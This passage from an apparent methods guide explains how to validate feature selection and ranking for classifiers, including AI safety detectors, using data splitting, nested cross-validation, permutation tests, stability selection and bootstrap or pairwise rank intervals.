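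Data carving is a variant of splitting that also uses the information left in the selection data after selection. It is more powerful than splitting, but Neufeld and colleagues note that the calculations can be difficult and that software isn't readily available.

The two halves must also be independent. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. Similarly, if a dataset contains twenty rewordings of one jailbreak, all twenty should go into the same half.

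### Different splits, different answers

Because the split is random, two researchers who apply the same method to the same data can reach different conclusions. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann call this a "p-value lottery" in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008). Ritzwoller and Romano give an example in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023), using data on 390 political candidates in Sierra Leone. They used cross-validation to tune a lasso that chose among 48 characteristics of the candidates. Depending on how the data were randomly divided into folds, the lasso could keep 14 characteristics or none, and each outcome had a probability above 20%.

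A researcher who tries several splits and reports the best one has added another round of selection. The researcher can avoid this by fixing the split in advance or by combining many splits. In Meinshausen and colleagues' method for combining splits, a feature gets a p-value of 1 in every split where the selection half didn't choose it. In the other splits, the researcher multiplies its p-value by the number of features chosen. The simplest combined p-value is twice the median, which can never be significant for a feature chosen in fewer than half of the splits. They recommend a more flexible version, which divides each quantile of the p-values by its level (which doubles the median), takes the smallest result for levels above 5%, and multiplies that by about 4 to correct for searching across levels. A feature chosen in fewer than half of the splits can then be significant if its p-values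 in those splits are small enough.

The guarantee for this method covers linear regression and assumes that selection on one half of the data almost always keeps every relevant feature. That assumption is hard to meet with thousands of overlapping latents. The combined p-value is also hard to interpret as a test of a jump, because the feature may be added to a different set in each split. Averaging over more splits makes a result more reproducible, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of labelled examples.

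### Splitting each observation

Data thinning keeps every row in both parts and divides the information within each observation instead. Suppose a measurement $Y$ is normal with an unknown mean and a known variance $\sigma^2$. The researcher decides what share $\varepsilon$ of the information to spend on selection, draws random noise $\zeta$ with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$, and computes

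$$Y^{\text{sel}}=\varepsilon Y+\zeta,\qquad Y^{\text{conf}}=(1-\varepsilon)Y-\zeta.$$

The two parts add up to $Y$. Sharing $Y$ gives them a covariance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$, which the noise cancels because it enters with opposite signs. The parts are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent, and the researcher can choose features on the first part and test them on the second. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that ordinary data splitting is a special case of the same principle.

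The cancellation depends on knowing the variance $\sigma^2$, which for a detector's feature has to include all the variation between examples of the same class. If the researcher uses too low a value, the parts stay positively correlated, and some of the chance variation that got a feature chosen carries over into its test. Thinning also works for several other distributions, including Poisson counts, but word counts usually vary more between texts than a Poisson distribution allows.

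Safety labels are a bigger obstacle because no one can thin a yes-or-no value into two independent, informative parts. *Data fission* (2021) allows the parts to be dependent, as long as the researcher knows the distribution of the second given the first. For example, a researcher could flip each label with a known probability, choose features using the resulting noisy labels, and test those features on the real labels, adjusting for the information already used to choose them. Neufeld and colleagues report that statisticians have applied fission to logistic regression but that the inference can be surprisingly difficult. For most detector studies, splitting the examples is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

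### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation tests on every example, but never with a detector whose features were chosen using that example. With five outer folds, the researcher holds out the first fold and runs the whole search, including the ordering, the signs, the tuning and the choice of $k$, on the other four. An inner cross-validation within those four folds compares the candidates. The researcher then trains the winning detector on all four folds and scores it on the first. The search is repeated from scratch with each of the other folds held out in turn.

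Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits as $K_o(K_i|\Lambda|+1)$, for $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ candidates. With five folds at each level and the 903 candidates in a full forward selection over 42 features, the total is 22,580 fits.

The result estimates how well the search procedure performs, since each of the five rounds may choose a different set of features. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) explains that the final model comes from running the search once more on all the data. This last search may choose a feature set that none of the outer folds tested. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove that, for least-squares regression, even ordinary cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the population rather than the error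 of the model at hand.

Nested cross-validation can't confirm a jump at a named feature, because each round may select different features. Suppose AUROC rises by 0.10 at the third step in all five rounds, but the search adds a different latent at that step each time. The averaged curve jumps at step three, but no single latent is responsible. A researcher can still estimate how much the search benefits from a particular feature by running the whole procedure once with that feature among the candidates and once without it.

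*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that researchers who only want to pick the best algorithm can often skip nesting, because a bias that is about equal for all algorithms doesn't change their order. This argument doesn't apply to ranking curves, where the bias can change from point to point. In the earlier calculation with 10,000 useless features, selecting features before cross-validation inflated AUROC by 0.36 with five features and by 0.47 with 20.

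### A heart-signal detector

Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, measured this bias in a real detector. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome is a congenital heart condition that leaves a subtle mark on an electrocardiogram. Only 142 of Altman's 66,951 recordings were positive. Altman used 115 of these for training and selection, and another 14 were in a test fold used only once. The main measure was average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is about 0.002 here for a random ranking.

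Altman built several detectors from pools of 173 to 5,184 candidate features. Each feature had to pass four checks, including that it pointed in the same direction in both source collections. Altman then ranked the surviving features by the standardised difference between the classes and trained a detector on the top $k$ for every $k$. Performance rose steeply with $k$ and then flattened. Altman started a finer search from the smallest $k$ that performed within a few percent of the maximum, and also varied the learning algorithm's settings in that search.

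For two of the detectors, Altman used the bootstrap interval around the best score to decide which settings were statistically tied with the best one, then chose the tied setting with the fewest features. This sensibly guards against adding features because of a small random rise in the curve. However, the interval describes only the best score and does not account for all the settings scoring the same recordings. A paired interval for the difference between each setting and the best one would usually be narrower and produce fewer ties. For the two detectors in the deployed system, Altman chose the setting with the highest score, and acknowledges that this makes their cross-validated results more optimistic.

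Altman selected features once, before cross-validation, and later repeated the selection inside each fold for two models that could use all the detectors' features. The models' average precision fell from 0.727 to 0.613 and from 0.740 to 0.610. Selecting features before cross-validation had therefore inflated each score by more than ten times the 0.009 by which the first model had appeared to beat the deployed system. The inflation is probably smaller for detectors with fewer candidate features, but Altman didn't measure it for them.

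The deployed system scored 0.717 in cross-validation and 0.595 on the test fold. Selection optimism could explain the drop, but so could chance, because with 14 positives the 95% interval for the test score runs from 0.346 to 0.854.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test can use all the examples for both selection and testing. It measures how large a jump the same search finds when there is no real effect.

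1. Run the whole search on the real labels and record the largest jump, $J$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the features as they are.
3. Rerun the whole search, including the ranking, signs and tuning, and record the largest jump $J^*$, wherever on the curve it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{J^*\ge J\}}{B+1}.$$

Recording the largest jump each time corrects for having searched the whole curve. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* applies the same idea to accuracy. The researchers tested ten feature-set sizes, kept the highest accuracy from each of 10,000 shuffles, and compared the real accuracies with those maxima.

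The number of shuffles sets the smallest possible p-value. Altman used five, so the minimum was 1/6, or about 0.17. With 999 shuffles the minimum is 0.001, but the whole search has to run a thousand times. Altman's shuffles brought average precision down to chance for every detector tested, yet the nested run still showed substantial selection optimism in the two combined models. A drop to chance therefore does not rule out selection bias.

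The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to all the features, alone or in combination. Rejecting it means that something in the features predicts the label, but not that one more feature helps a detector that already works. Shuffling the labels destroys the contribution of the earlier features as well.

This can mislead in both directions. In the earlier example of 21 useless features and 50 examples per class, the largest jump on a shuffled curve will usually be the first, at about 0.11, so a real jump of 0.08 at the fifth step would look unremarkable. Conversely, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first latent raised AUROC by 0.339. That jump would almost certainly make the test significant, but the result would not show whether the rise of 0.048 between 20 and 50 latents was real.

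*Selective Sequential Model Selection* (Fithian, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two hypotheses that a researcher could test at a later step. The complete null is that the features already chosen are sufficient. The incremental null is that the feature just added doesn't improve on them. A claim that the added feature produced a jump in performance contradicts the incremental null.

Their max-t test for forward selection in linear regression tests the complete null, which is that no remaining feature helps once the chosen features are included. It simulates new outcomes that keep their relationship with the chosen features, then records how well the best remaining feature does in each simulation. In data on 442 diabetes patients with 64 candidate features, the fifth feature had an ordinary p-value that rounded to 0.00 and a max-t p-value of 0.08. A significant result would show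 that some remaining feature helps, but not necessarily the one the search added. Confirmation data provide a more direct test of a named feature.

A different shuffle can help explain a jump in AUROC. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, shuffle each feature's values separately within each class. This preserves each feature's own relationship to the class but removes the links between features within a class. In the earlier suppressor example, it would lower the pair's AUROC from 0.948 to about 0.760, showing that the jump came from the correlation between the two features.

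### Keeping confounders in place

A detector can also perform well by using something associated with the label, such as the dataset a prompt came from. If 80% of prompts from one source and 20% from another are unsafe, a feature that identifies the source will have a high AUROC. Ordinary shuffling breaks the link between source and label, so the feature passes the test.

*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) instead shuffles the labels within each level of the confounder. If the confounder is the prompts' source, each source keeps its share of unsafe prompts, and the shuffled results show how well a detector can do from the source alone. In one simulation, the shuffled AUROCs centred near 0.9 and the real one was about 0.98, so the classifier had learned something beyond the confounder. In another, the real AUROC was about 0.75, but the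 p-value was 0.59 because the confounder explained all of the classifier's performance.

The distance between the shuffled results and 0.5 is a less reliable measure of how much the confounder contributes. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) later showed in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* that this measure is correct only when the confounder accounts for the whole association between features and labels. The method also requires at least some groups to contain both classes. If all the unsafe prompts come from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, shuffling within datasets changes nothing, and no test on those examples can distinguish a safety detector from a dataset detector.

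## Would the same features be chosen again?

Splitting the data keeps the test of a chosen feature valid, but it doesn't show whether the search would choose that feature again on another sample. If the search would choose a different one, the jump may be real, but the original feature may deserve little of the credit. Cancer researchers ran into this problem in the early 2000s, when teams studying the same disease published lists of predictive genes that barely overlapped.

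### Gene lists that depended on the patients

In 2002 van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity predicted whether a breast cancer would spread within five years. They had ranked the genes by correlation with the outcome in 78 patients and tested the resulting classifier on another 19. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2007), in *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer*, describe how they repeated the ranking on 500 random samples of 78 from the same 97 patients, each time keeping the 50 genes most correlated with the outcome. At least one list included each of 564 different genes. Only 14 of the 70 published genes appeared in more than half of the lists, along with 10 genes that were not among the 70.

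Any two samples of 78 patients from the 97 share at least 59, so lists from separate groups of patients would have differed even more. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, estimated how much more, using 96 of these patients and 5,852 genes. When they drew overlapping groups of 77 patients, two top-70 lists shared 33.7 genes on average. The average fell to 12.2 when they drew patients with replacement to imitate independent groups of 77.

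Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes that correlated with the outcome, at an expected false discovery rate of 10%. Many of these genes were about equally informative. The best had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, each with a standard error of about 0.1, so using a different set of patients was enough to change the ranking.

They also built classifiers from successive groups of 70 genes further down the list. In more than 70% of 1,000 random splits, at least one lower group did as well as the top 70 on both the training patients and the 19 test patients. This probably exaggerates how interchangeable the genes are, since there were about 80 lower groups and some would match the top one by luck. But Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, saw a similar pattern in a much larger pool of 1,372 samples. Lists built from 600 samples overlapped by only 17% on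 average, while different lists built from just 300 samples gave the same prediction for about 95% of patients. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that reaching a typical overlap of 50% would take several thousand patients.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's selection of SAE latents is a similar case. They picked the top 100 from thousands of overlapping latents using only 61 failures. The resulting detector's high AUROC is little evidence that another sample would have produced the same 100.

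### Measuring agreement between sets

The simplest measure of agreement between two selected sets $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Its weakness is that large sets overlap by chance. Nogueira and colleagues proposed an index, reviewed in *FSDEM* (2024), that is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose a search over $p$ features runs on $M$ samples and chooses $q$ features on average. Let $h_j$ be feature $j$'s selection frequency, the share of the samples in which the search chooses it. The index is

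$$1-\frac{\frac1p\sum_{j}\frac{M}{M-1}h_j(1-h_j)}{\frac qp\left(1-\frac qp\right)}.$$

The numerator is the variance in whether a feature is selected, averaged over the features. It is zero if the search always chooses the same features. The denominator is the variance expected if the search picked $q$ features at random.

| Two sets from 21 features | Features shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Chance-corrected index |
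|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features each | 3 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 15 features each | 11 | 10.7 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

The larger sets have the higher Jaccard index even though they agree barely more than random sets would. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) counts at least 16 measures of this kind and reports that only Nogueira's has all five properties its designers consider desirable. Nogueira's measure gives Ein-Dor and colleagues' gene lists 0.48 for the overlapping groups of patients and 0.16 for the groups drawn with replacement.

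### Stability selection

An agreement index describes the whole search. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) proposes the following procedure for finding which individual features recur. It works with almost any selector.

1. Draw a random half of the labelled examples, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half and record the features it chooses.
3. Repeat about 100 times and compute each feature's selection frequency.
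4. Keep the features whose frequency is at least a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

For a ranking curve, the selector could be forward selection stopped after $q$ steps. With 42 features and five steps, each half-sample takes 200 fits, so 100 half-samples take 20,000. As with data splitting, any tuning has to happen inside the half-sample, and related examples should stay together. For a selector run at several settings, such as different lasso penalties, Meinshausen and Bühlmann use each feature's highest selection frequency across those settings.

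They tested the idea on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which made the other 4,082 useless for prediction but preserved the correlations among them. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Across repeated selections, at least four of the six intact genes were chosen clearly more often than the shuffled ones, and all six were when the researchers also varied the lasso's penalty randomly from gene to gene.

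### How many false selections to expect

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a limit on the expected number of useless features that pass the threshold. If $V$ is that number,

$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p},$$

where $q$ is the average number of features chosen from a half-sample, under any of the settings tried, and $p$ is the number of candidates.

Suppose a useless feature has at most an average chance, $q/p$, of being chosen from a half-sample. Two halves with no examples in common give independent results, so the chance that the feature is chosen from both is at most $(q/p)^2$. If its selection frequency over many such pairs is at least $\pi$, it must be chosen from both halves in at least a share $2\pi-1$ of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, this happens with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. Summing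 over at most $p$ useless features gives the bound.

With 1,000 candidates, 20 choices per half-sample and a threshold of 0.9, a useless feature has at most a 2% chance of being selected from one half and a 0.04% chance of being selected from both. Dividing 0.04% by 0.8 gives 0.05%, so the expected number of false selections among all 1,000 candidates is at most 0.5. This bound is useful because up to 22 features could pass the threshold.

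With 21 candidates, five choices and a threshold of 0.8, the bound on the expected number of useless features selected is $25/(0.6\times21)$, or about 2. The selection frequencies add up to five, so at most six features can reach the threshold, and the guarantee allows a third of them to be useless. Even at a threshold of 0.9, the search could keep only two features per half-sample if the bound is to be below 0.5, whereas a search over 24,576 latents could keep 99. Stability selection therefore offers the least protection for the short lists of hand-made features that many detectors use.

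The bound assumes that the selector does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept, and that the useless features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would leave the probabilities of selection unchanged. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the exchangeability assumption "perhaps stronger than one would wish", although the bound held up well in their examples with real data. Detector features probably violate exchangeability often. For instance, a useless text statistic that correlates with a useful one gets chosen more often than a useless statistic that correlates with nothing.

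### Complementary pairs and integrated paths

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, draw the half-samples in complementary pairs, each made up of a random half of the data and the remaining half. Their proof works for any number of pairs, even one, whereas the original proof required using every possible half-sample, which is never practical.

They also drop the exchangeability assumption by bounding a different quantity: the number of features that pass the threshold despite having a low probability of being selected from a half-sample. If the selector picks 50 of 1,000 features, the average selection probability is 5%, and a threshold of 0.6 lets through at most a quarter as many features below that average as a single run on half the data. This version is safer to apply to detectors, but its guarantee is weaker. A useless feature that the selector systematically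 picks has a high selection probability, so the bound doesn't count it as an error.

Shah and Samworth get a tighter bound by assuming that the share of pairs in which a feature is chosen in both halves has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 pairs and the original assumptions about useless features, the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.17 in the example with 1,000 candidates and from 2 to 1 in the example with 21.

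Stability selection tends to miss real features. *Integrated path stability selection* (Melikechi and Miller, 2024) reports simulations with 200 examples and 1,000 features, 20 of them real. Stability selection usually made no false selections but found few of the real features. A cross-validated lasso found about 14 of them, along with more than 50 useless ones. The paper also cites several studies in which stability selection's results depended heavily on the threshold, contrary to Meinshausen and Bühlmann's experience.

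Melikechi and Miller's method replaces a feature's highest selection frequency across penalty settings with an average over the settings. Before averaging, it converts each frequency $h$ to $(2h-1)^3$ if $h$ is at least 0.5, and to zero otherwise. A frequency of 0.9 counts for 0.51, and a frequency of 0.6 for only 0.008. This allows a much tighter bound on false selections, so more features can pass for the same permitted number of them. On 62 colon samples with 1,908 genes and a target of half a false selection, the original method selected one gene, Shah and Samworth's single-peak version selected two, and the new method selected 16. Melikechi and Miller found publications linking all 16 to colon cancer, but this is a weak check because researchers have linked many genes to cancer.

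The tighter, cubed bound needs a stronger assumption. The probability that both halves choose a useless feature in three separate pairs must be at most $(q/p)^6$, as if the pairs were independent. But all the pairs reuse the same examples, so a feature that looks good by luck in the full dataset tends to look good in every pair. If all the features were useless and exchangeable, each would have exactly the average chance of selection, and this shared luck would violate the condition. Melikechi and Miller's main simulations had at least ten real features, which take up many of the selections and leave the useless ones with a below-average chance. A researcher who doubts that any feature works can check by shuffling the labels, rerunning the method and counting how many features pass.

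### Near-copies split the vote

A feature can also fall below the threshold because the dataset contains a similar one. Suppose a hallucination detector can use the number of characters or the number of tokens in an answer. Once the search has selected one, the other adds almost nothing. If small differences between half-samples determine which is selected first, each has a selection frequency of about 0.5 and neither reaches a threshold of 0.6, even though the search selected a measure of length in every half-sample.

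Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that the lasso can select a weaker feature more often than stronger features that are near-copies of each other. In their example, two features are near-copies of one hidden signal, and a third carries a separate, slightly weaker signal. If the lasso keeps two features, the third one's selection frequency approaches 100% as the sample grows, while each near-copy's approaches 50%. Stability selection then ranks the weakest predictor first. In their simulation with 200 examples and ten near-copies, many weaker features were also selected more often than the near-copies, even though each near-copy predicted the outcome better than any feature outside the group.

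Their remedy is to group similar features into clusters and count the half-samples in which the selector chooses at least one member. In the length example, the cluster's frequency would be 100%. Shah and Samworth's bounds also apply to clusters. The researcher has to supply the clusters, from knowledge of the features or from correlations between them. The resulting claim is about the cluster, so the researcher could justifiably say that answer length recurs, but not that token count does.

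Faletto and Bien then replace each cluster with an average of its members, optionally weighted by their selection frequencies. This works well when the members are noisy copies of one signal, but badly when one of them is a suppressor. A clustering algorithm would probably group $X_1$ and $X_2$ from the earlier suppressor example, but their unweighted average has an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.760 for $X_1$ alone. Researchers should therefore check that averaging a cluster doesn't lower performance.

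Near-copies also cause problems for agreement measures, because Nogueira's index treats swapping character count for token count as full disagreement. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares alternatives that count similar features toward agreement. Across all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, the adjusted measures differed strongly from the unadjusted one, and the adjusted measure without a correction for chance differed strongly from all the others.

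A useless feature can also be selected more often because it is correlated with a useful one. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) tries to exclude such features by resampling the examples, adding several levels of random noise to the feature values, and averaging the selection frequencies.

### A recurring feature can have a small jump

Selection frequency depends on the sample size as well as on the strength of the feature. Suppose a selector keeps the feature with the largest mean difference between the classes, and the candidates are 20 independent useless features and one weak feature with a mean difference of 0.2, which gives it an AUROC of 0.56. With 25 examples per class in each half-sample, the selector chooses the weak feature about 15% of the time. With 2,000 per class it does so practically every time, although the AUROC is still 0.56. Two near-copies with AUROCs of 0.76 could have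 frequencies of only 50% each. A frequency of 100% therefore means that the selector reliably chooses a feature over the other candidates, but the feature's jump can still be tiny.

Resampling also repeats any systematic mistake in the search. In the earlier three-feature example, stopping forward selection after two steps would miss the best pair in nearly every large half-sample, so $X_2$ would have a selection frequency close to zero. Similarly, if a flaw in the full dataset lets a feature reveal which source dataset a prompt came from, that feature will recur in every half-sample.

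Averaging a feature's jump over the half-samples that chose it brings back the optimistic bias of measuring the jump on selection data. Measuring it on the opposite halves doesn't fully remove the bias, because those halves also contributed to the selection frequency used to choose the feature. An unbiased estimate requires confirmation data kept out of all the half-samples.

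## How uncertain are a feature's rank and the place of the jump?

Selection frequency is how often a search picks a feature, but a ranking curve also depends on the order in which the search adds features. If two features swap places, a jump can move to another step or be attributed to a different feature. Bootstrapping the ranking shows how easily this happens.

### Ranking the features again in each resample

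1. Draw a new sample from the labelled examples with replacement, keeping the number in each class fixed.
2. Recompute every feature's importance on that sample.
3. Rank the features again.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and tabulate the ranks that each feature received.

In the earlier suppressor example, the three features have individual population AUROCs of 0.802 for $X_3$, 0.760 for $X_1$ and 0.500 for $X_2$. If a sample with 50 examples per class happens to match these values, the gap between the top two features is 0.042, with a standard error of 0.065. The gap varies between resamples by about its standard error, so $X_1$ ranks above $X_3$ in about 26% of them.

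| Feature | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| $X_1$ | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| $X_2$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) saw similar swaps in real data. They used SHAP values to rank seven features of a model that predicts bicycle rentals in each of 1,000 separate samples of 50 observations. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples. Another, which differed only in the order of "month" and "working day", appeared in 29.1%.

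### Near-ties

The bootstrap treats the gap in the sample as if it were the true gap, so it can overstate how reliably one of two nearly tied features ranks first. If features A and B are exactly tied, each should come first in half of all new samples. But the sample gap is almost never zero, and if A leads B by $Z$ standard errors, A also leads in a share $\Phi(Z)$ of the resamples. Since $Z$ is a standard normal variable when the features are tied, that share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and there is a 10% chance that one of the two features leads in more than 95% of resamples. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the gap and its standard error shrink together.

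Hall and Miller (2009) prove in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that the standard bootstrap fails in this way whenever there are ties or near-ties. In their example, five items are tied, and the estimate for one is a standard error too high while the other four are exactly right. That item's rank would average 3 with a variance of 2 in new samples, but it averages 1.95 with a variance of 1.4 in resamples. The bootstrap therefore ranks the item too high and understates the uncertainty.

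In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) show that a bootstrap interval's chance of containing the true rank tends to zero as the number of tied items grows. Under their definition, items tied for the top all have rank 1, but when there are many of them, each comes first in only a small share of resamples.

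With only two features, the share of resamples in which they swap still works as an approximate one-sided p-value for the difference between them. The 26% in the table means that the sample is weak evidence that $X_3$ is better than $X_1$, not that a new study would have a 26% chance of reversing the order.

Hall and Miller propose drawing fewer examples in each resample than the dataset contains. Drawing a quarter as many doubles the standard error and reduces the chance that one of two tied features leads in more than 95% of resamples from 10% to 0.1%. When they ranked 75 Australian schools by exam results, resamples of about a third of the original size made the intervals 58% longer on average. However, small resamples also make real differences harder to detect, and the researcher has to choose the size.

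*Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties and Near Ties* (Xie, Singh and Zhang, 2009) instead changes the definition of a rank. An ordinary rank counts each competitor as either ahead or behind, so a tiny change in a score can move an item by a whole place. In the smoothed version, a competitor with nearly the same score counts as about half a place. The researcher has to choose how close the scores must be for this to apply.

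These choices can greatly change the width of the intervals. In *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors*, König, Stern and Tol (2022) ranked 319 economics journals. The 95% intervals for a journal's rank were 53 places wide on average with the plain bootstrap and 98 with Xie and colleagues' correction. Changing the definition of "nearly the same" widened the corrected intervals to 183 places. Mogstad and colleagues' method, which compares the journals in pairs, gave 193. The same journal came first with every method.

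### Intervals from pairwise comparisons

The pairwise approach tests which features differ in importance, then finds the ranks compatible with those differences. This avoids bootstrapping the ranks themselves.

In Neuhof and Benjamini's version, each example contributes one importance value per feature, such as the absolute SHAP value, and a feature's overall importance is the average. For every pair of features, the researcher runs a paired t-test in each direction and adjusts the p-values for the number of tests, for example by Holm's method. With $p$ features and rank 1 as the most important, feature $j$'s interval runs from

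$$L_j=1+\#\{k:\ k\text{ is significantly more important than }j\}$$

to

$$U_j=p-\#\{k:\ k\text{ is significantly less important than }j\}.$$

If the adjustment keeps the chance of any false claim about a pair below 10%, the probability that every interval contains its feature's true rank is at least 90%. This is because the interval for feature $j$ can start too low in the ranking only if the tests place more features above $j$ than there really are, which requires at least one false claim. The same argument works for the other end. Tied features aren't a problem, because the tests will usually fail to separate them and their intervals will overlap.

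In the bicycle example, ranking the seven features requires 42 one-sided tests. With 50 observations, the 90% intervals put hour first and year second. Temperature could be third or fourth, working day third to fifth, and month fourth or fifth. The intervals remain valid if the researcher uses them to choose features. For instance, the researcher can be 90% confident that the true top three are among the four features whose intervals include third place or higher.

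The "true rank" is the one that unlimited data would give for the same trained model, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from training. Neuhof and Benjamini also tried to measure that uncertainty by retraining a model 10 or 40 times on samples of about 3,000 criminal records and treating each run's importance values as one observation. But the dataset has only 6,172 records, so the training samples overlap, and adding more runs would keep narrowing the intervals without adding new data.

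In most of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the intervals were wider than necessary and covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time. The exception was a simulation in which a few examples had extremely large importance values. There, intervals with Holm's adjustment covered all the true ranks in only 8% of trials with 100 examples and 1% with 3,000. A bootstrap-based adjustment raised coverage to 63% and 14%, still well below 90%. Rarely active SAE latents could easily produce such extreme values, because they matter a lot for a few prompts and not at all for the rest. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test in such cases.

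AUROC isn't an average of one value per example, so the paired t-test doesn't apply to it directly. Mogstad and colleagues' method needs only an estimate for each feature and valid simultaneous intervals for the differences. A researcher can bootstrap the differences between the features' AUROCs, record the largest standardised error in each resample, and use the 95th percentile of those errors as the critical value for every pair. The bootstrap works for these differences because they change smoothly with the data, but it fails for ranks, which change in whole steps.

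Mogstad and colleagues' guarantee still relies on large samples, so it may not hold for detectors with only a few dozen failures. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) offers a method that is valid at any sample size, but the researcher has to know the noise distribution well enough to simulate it.

More data from one source also can't show how a ranking varies between sources. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), which ranks AI models, distinguishes confidence intervals from prediction intervals for a model's rank on another task. The confidence intervals narrow as data accumulate, but the prediction intervals may not. Similarly, a detector's best feature on one language model may rank fifth on another, even if the researcher measures both ranks precisely.

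### RAMPART

Feature rankings are unstable partly because researchers often approximate Shapley values by random sampling. In tests of these approximations, *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) could not verify even the top-ranked feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs.

Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, reduce this noise by concentrating computation on features that might be among the top $k$. Their algorithm, RAMPART, trains many small models, each on a "minipatch", a random subset of both the examples and the features. It ranks the features within each minipatch and averages each feature's ranks across minipatches. It then discards the lower-ranked half and repeats the process with the rest until roughly $k$ features remain.

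Chen and colleagues tested RAMPART on simulated data with 500 features, ten of which affected the outcome with steadily decreasing strength. Each minipatch had 125 examples and 10 features. RAMPART used six rounds of 2,000 minipatches, and a version without the halving used 10,000 in total. RAMPART's rankings were consistently closer to the true order than those of the simpler version, SHAP, permutation importance or the models' built-in measures. They also plotted ranking curves on a 70/30 split of the data, and the classification error was lowest when they added features in RAMPART's order.

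They then ranked 1,104 genes by how well they predicted the response of 259 cancer cell lines to a drug. RAMPART's top ten was the only list in which any known biological process was significantly over-represented. This result is encouraging, but no one knows the correct order of the genes.

Chen and colleagues prove that RAMPART finds the correct top-$k$ order with high probability if it uses enough minipatches. The proof assumes that there are no ties in the top $k$ and that, when two features share a minipatch, the better one ranks higher more than half the time. That probability is over the random choice of minipatches, so the proof doesn't cover a dataset in which the weaker of two features happens to look better. It also requires an impractical number of minipatches. For 95% confidence with 500 features, the version without halving would need more than two billion.

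RAMPART could also miss a suppressor. If each minipatch contains 10 of 500 features, a minipatch with $X_2$ has less than a 2% chance of also containing $X_1$, the feature that makes $X_2$ useful. RAMPART would therefore probably rank $X_2$ among the useless features and might discard it in the first round. It also returns an order without intervals, so a researcher would have to rerun it on resampled data to see how much the order depends on the sample.

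### Bootstrapping the whole curve

A researcher can bootstrap the ranking curve with the order held fixed, or rank the features again in every resample.

The fixed-order version keeps the trained detectors, resamples the examples they scored and recomputes AUROC at each step. It requires no new training, but it measures only evaluation noise, the variation from scoring a limited number of examples. It doesn't correct for selection bias. For the best 20 of 10,000 useless features in the earlier calculation, a fixed-order bootstrap would put a band from about 0.94 to 1.00 around the cross-validated AUROC of 0.97, although the true value is 0.50.

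The re-ranked version repeats the entire search in each resample, including the ordering, signs, tuning and training. The spread of the resulting curves therefore also includes selection noise, the variation from choosing different features. With 42 features and forward selection, 200 resamples require 180,600 fits. Sorting features once by their individual scores is much faster, so re-ranking would be practical even for Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 24,576 latents.

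The researcher should score each re-ranked curve on the examples that its resample left out, about 37% of the dataset, because they were used neither to rank the features nor to train the detector. A bootstrap sample contains many duplicates, so ten-fold cross-validation inside it would put copies of about 59% of the scored examples in the training folds. Scoring on the full original dataset is no better, since about 63% of those examples are in the resample.

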